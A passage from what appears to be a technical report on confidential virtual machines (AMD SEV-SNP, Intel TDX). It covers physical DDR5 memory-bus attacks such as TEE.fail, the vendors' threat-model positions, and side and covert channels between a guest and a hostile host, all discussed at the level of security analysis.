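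Researchers have also broken confidential computing with equipment attached to a machine's memory. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed one such attack, TEE.fail, in October 2025. It works on servers with current DDR5 memory. Shen and Qin report that on Intel machines it recovered a key that TDX attestation depends on. On AMD machines the attestation key stayed safe in its separate processor, but *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* warns that keys used inside a guest may leak. In the test run, one of those keys is the receipt key. If it leaked, the customer could receive a forged receipt alongside a genuine hardware report.

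Both vendors consider such attacks out of scope for their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change Intel's earlier position on physical attacks of this type. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of the attack being used outside research. It also reported that the attack worked with ciphertext hiding switched on, so the last check in the table doesn't stop it.

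The limits of the threat model aren't completely fixed. AMD added the start-up memory check after an earlier physical attack. In December 2025 it also released firmware against another physical attack, even though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as outside the threat model.

The exclusion of physical attacks matters to the customer because, as Asad and colleagues observe, in most clouds one company both runs the hypervisor and houses the machine. SEV-SNP is designed to protect the customer from that company's hypervisor, but the customer must still trust the company with the hardware. That trust is reasonable for a large provider with guarded buildings and a reputation to lose, but unwise for a small operator who owns the server and whom the customer already suspects of cutting corners. A customer with such an operator is better off if the operator rents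 confidential machines from a third party, because the operator then has no physical access to the hardware.

### Side channels and covert channels

A guest shares caches and other parts of the processor with the host, so a hostile host can sometimes infer the guest's data through side channels. AMD has closed some of these channels and made others harder to use, but according to Asad and colleagues, SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee protection against them.

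A poisoned package in the guest can read the source code and signal its contents to the host by varying its own activity. This is easier for the host to exploit than an ordinary side channel, which depends on what software reveals by accident. Network rules don't block the signal because it uses no connection, and the launch measurement doesn't change. Giving the guest dedicated processor cores would remove some of the shared hardware, but the host would still see when the guest stops to request a service from it.
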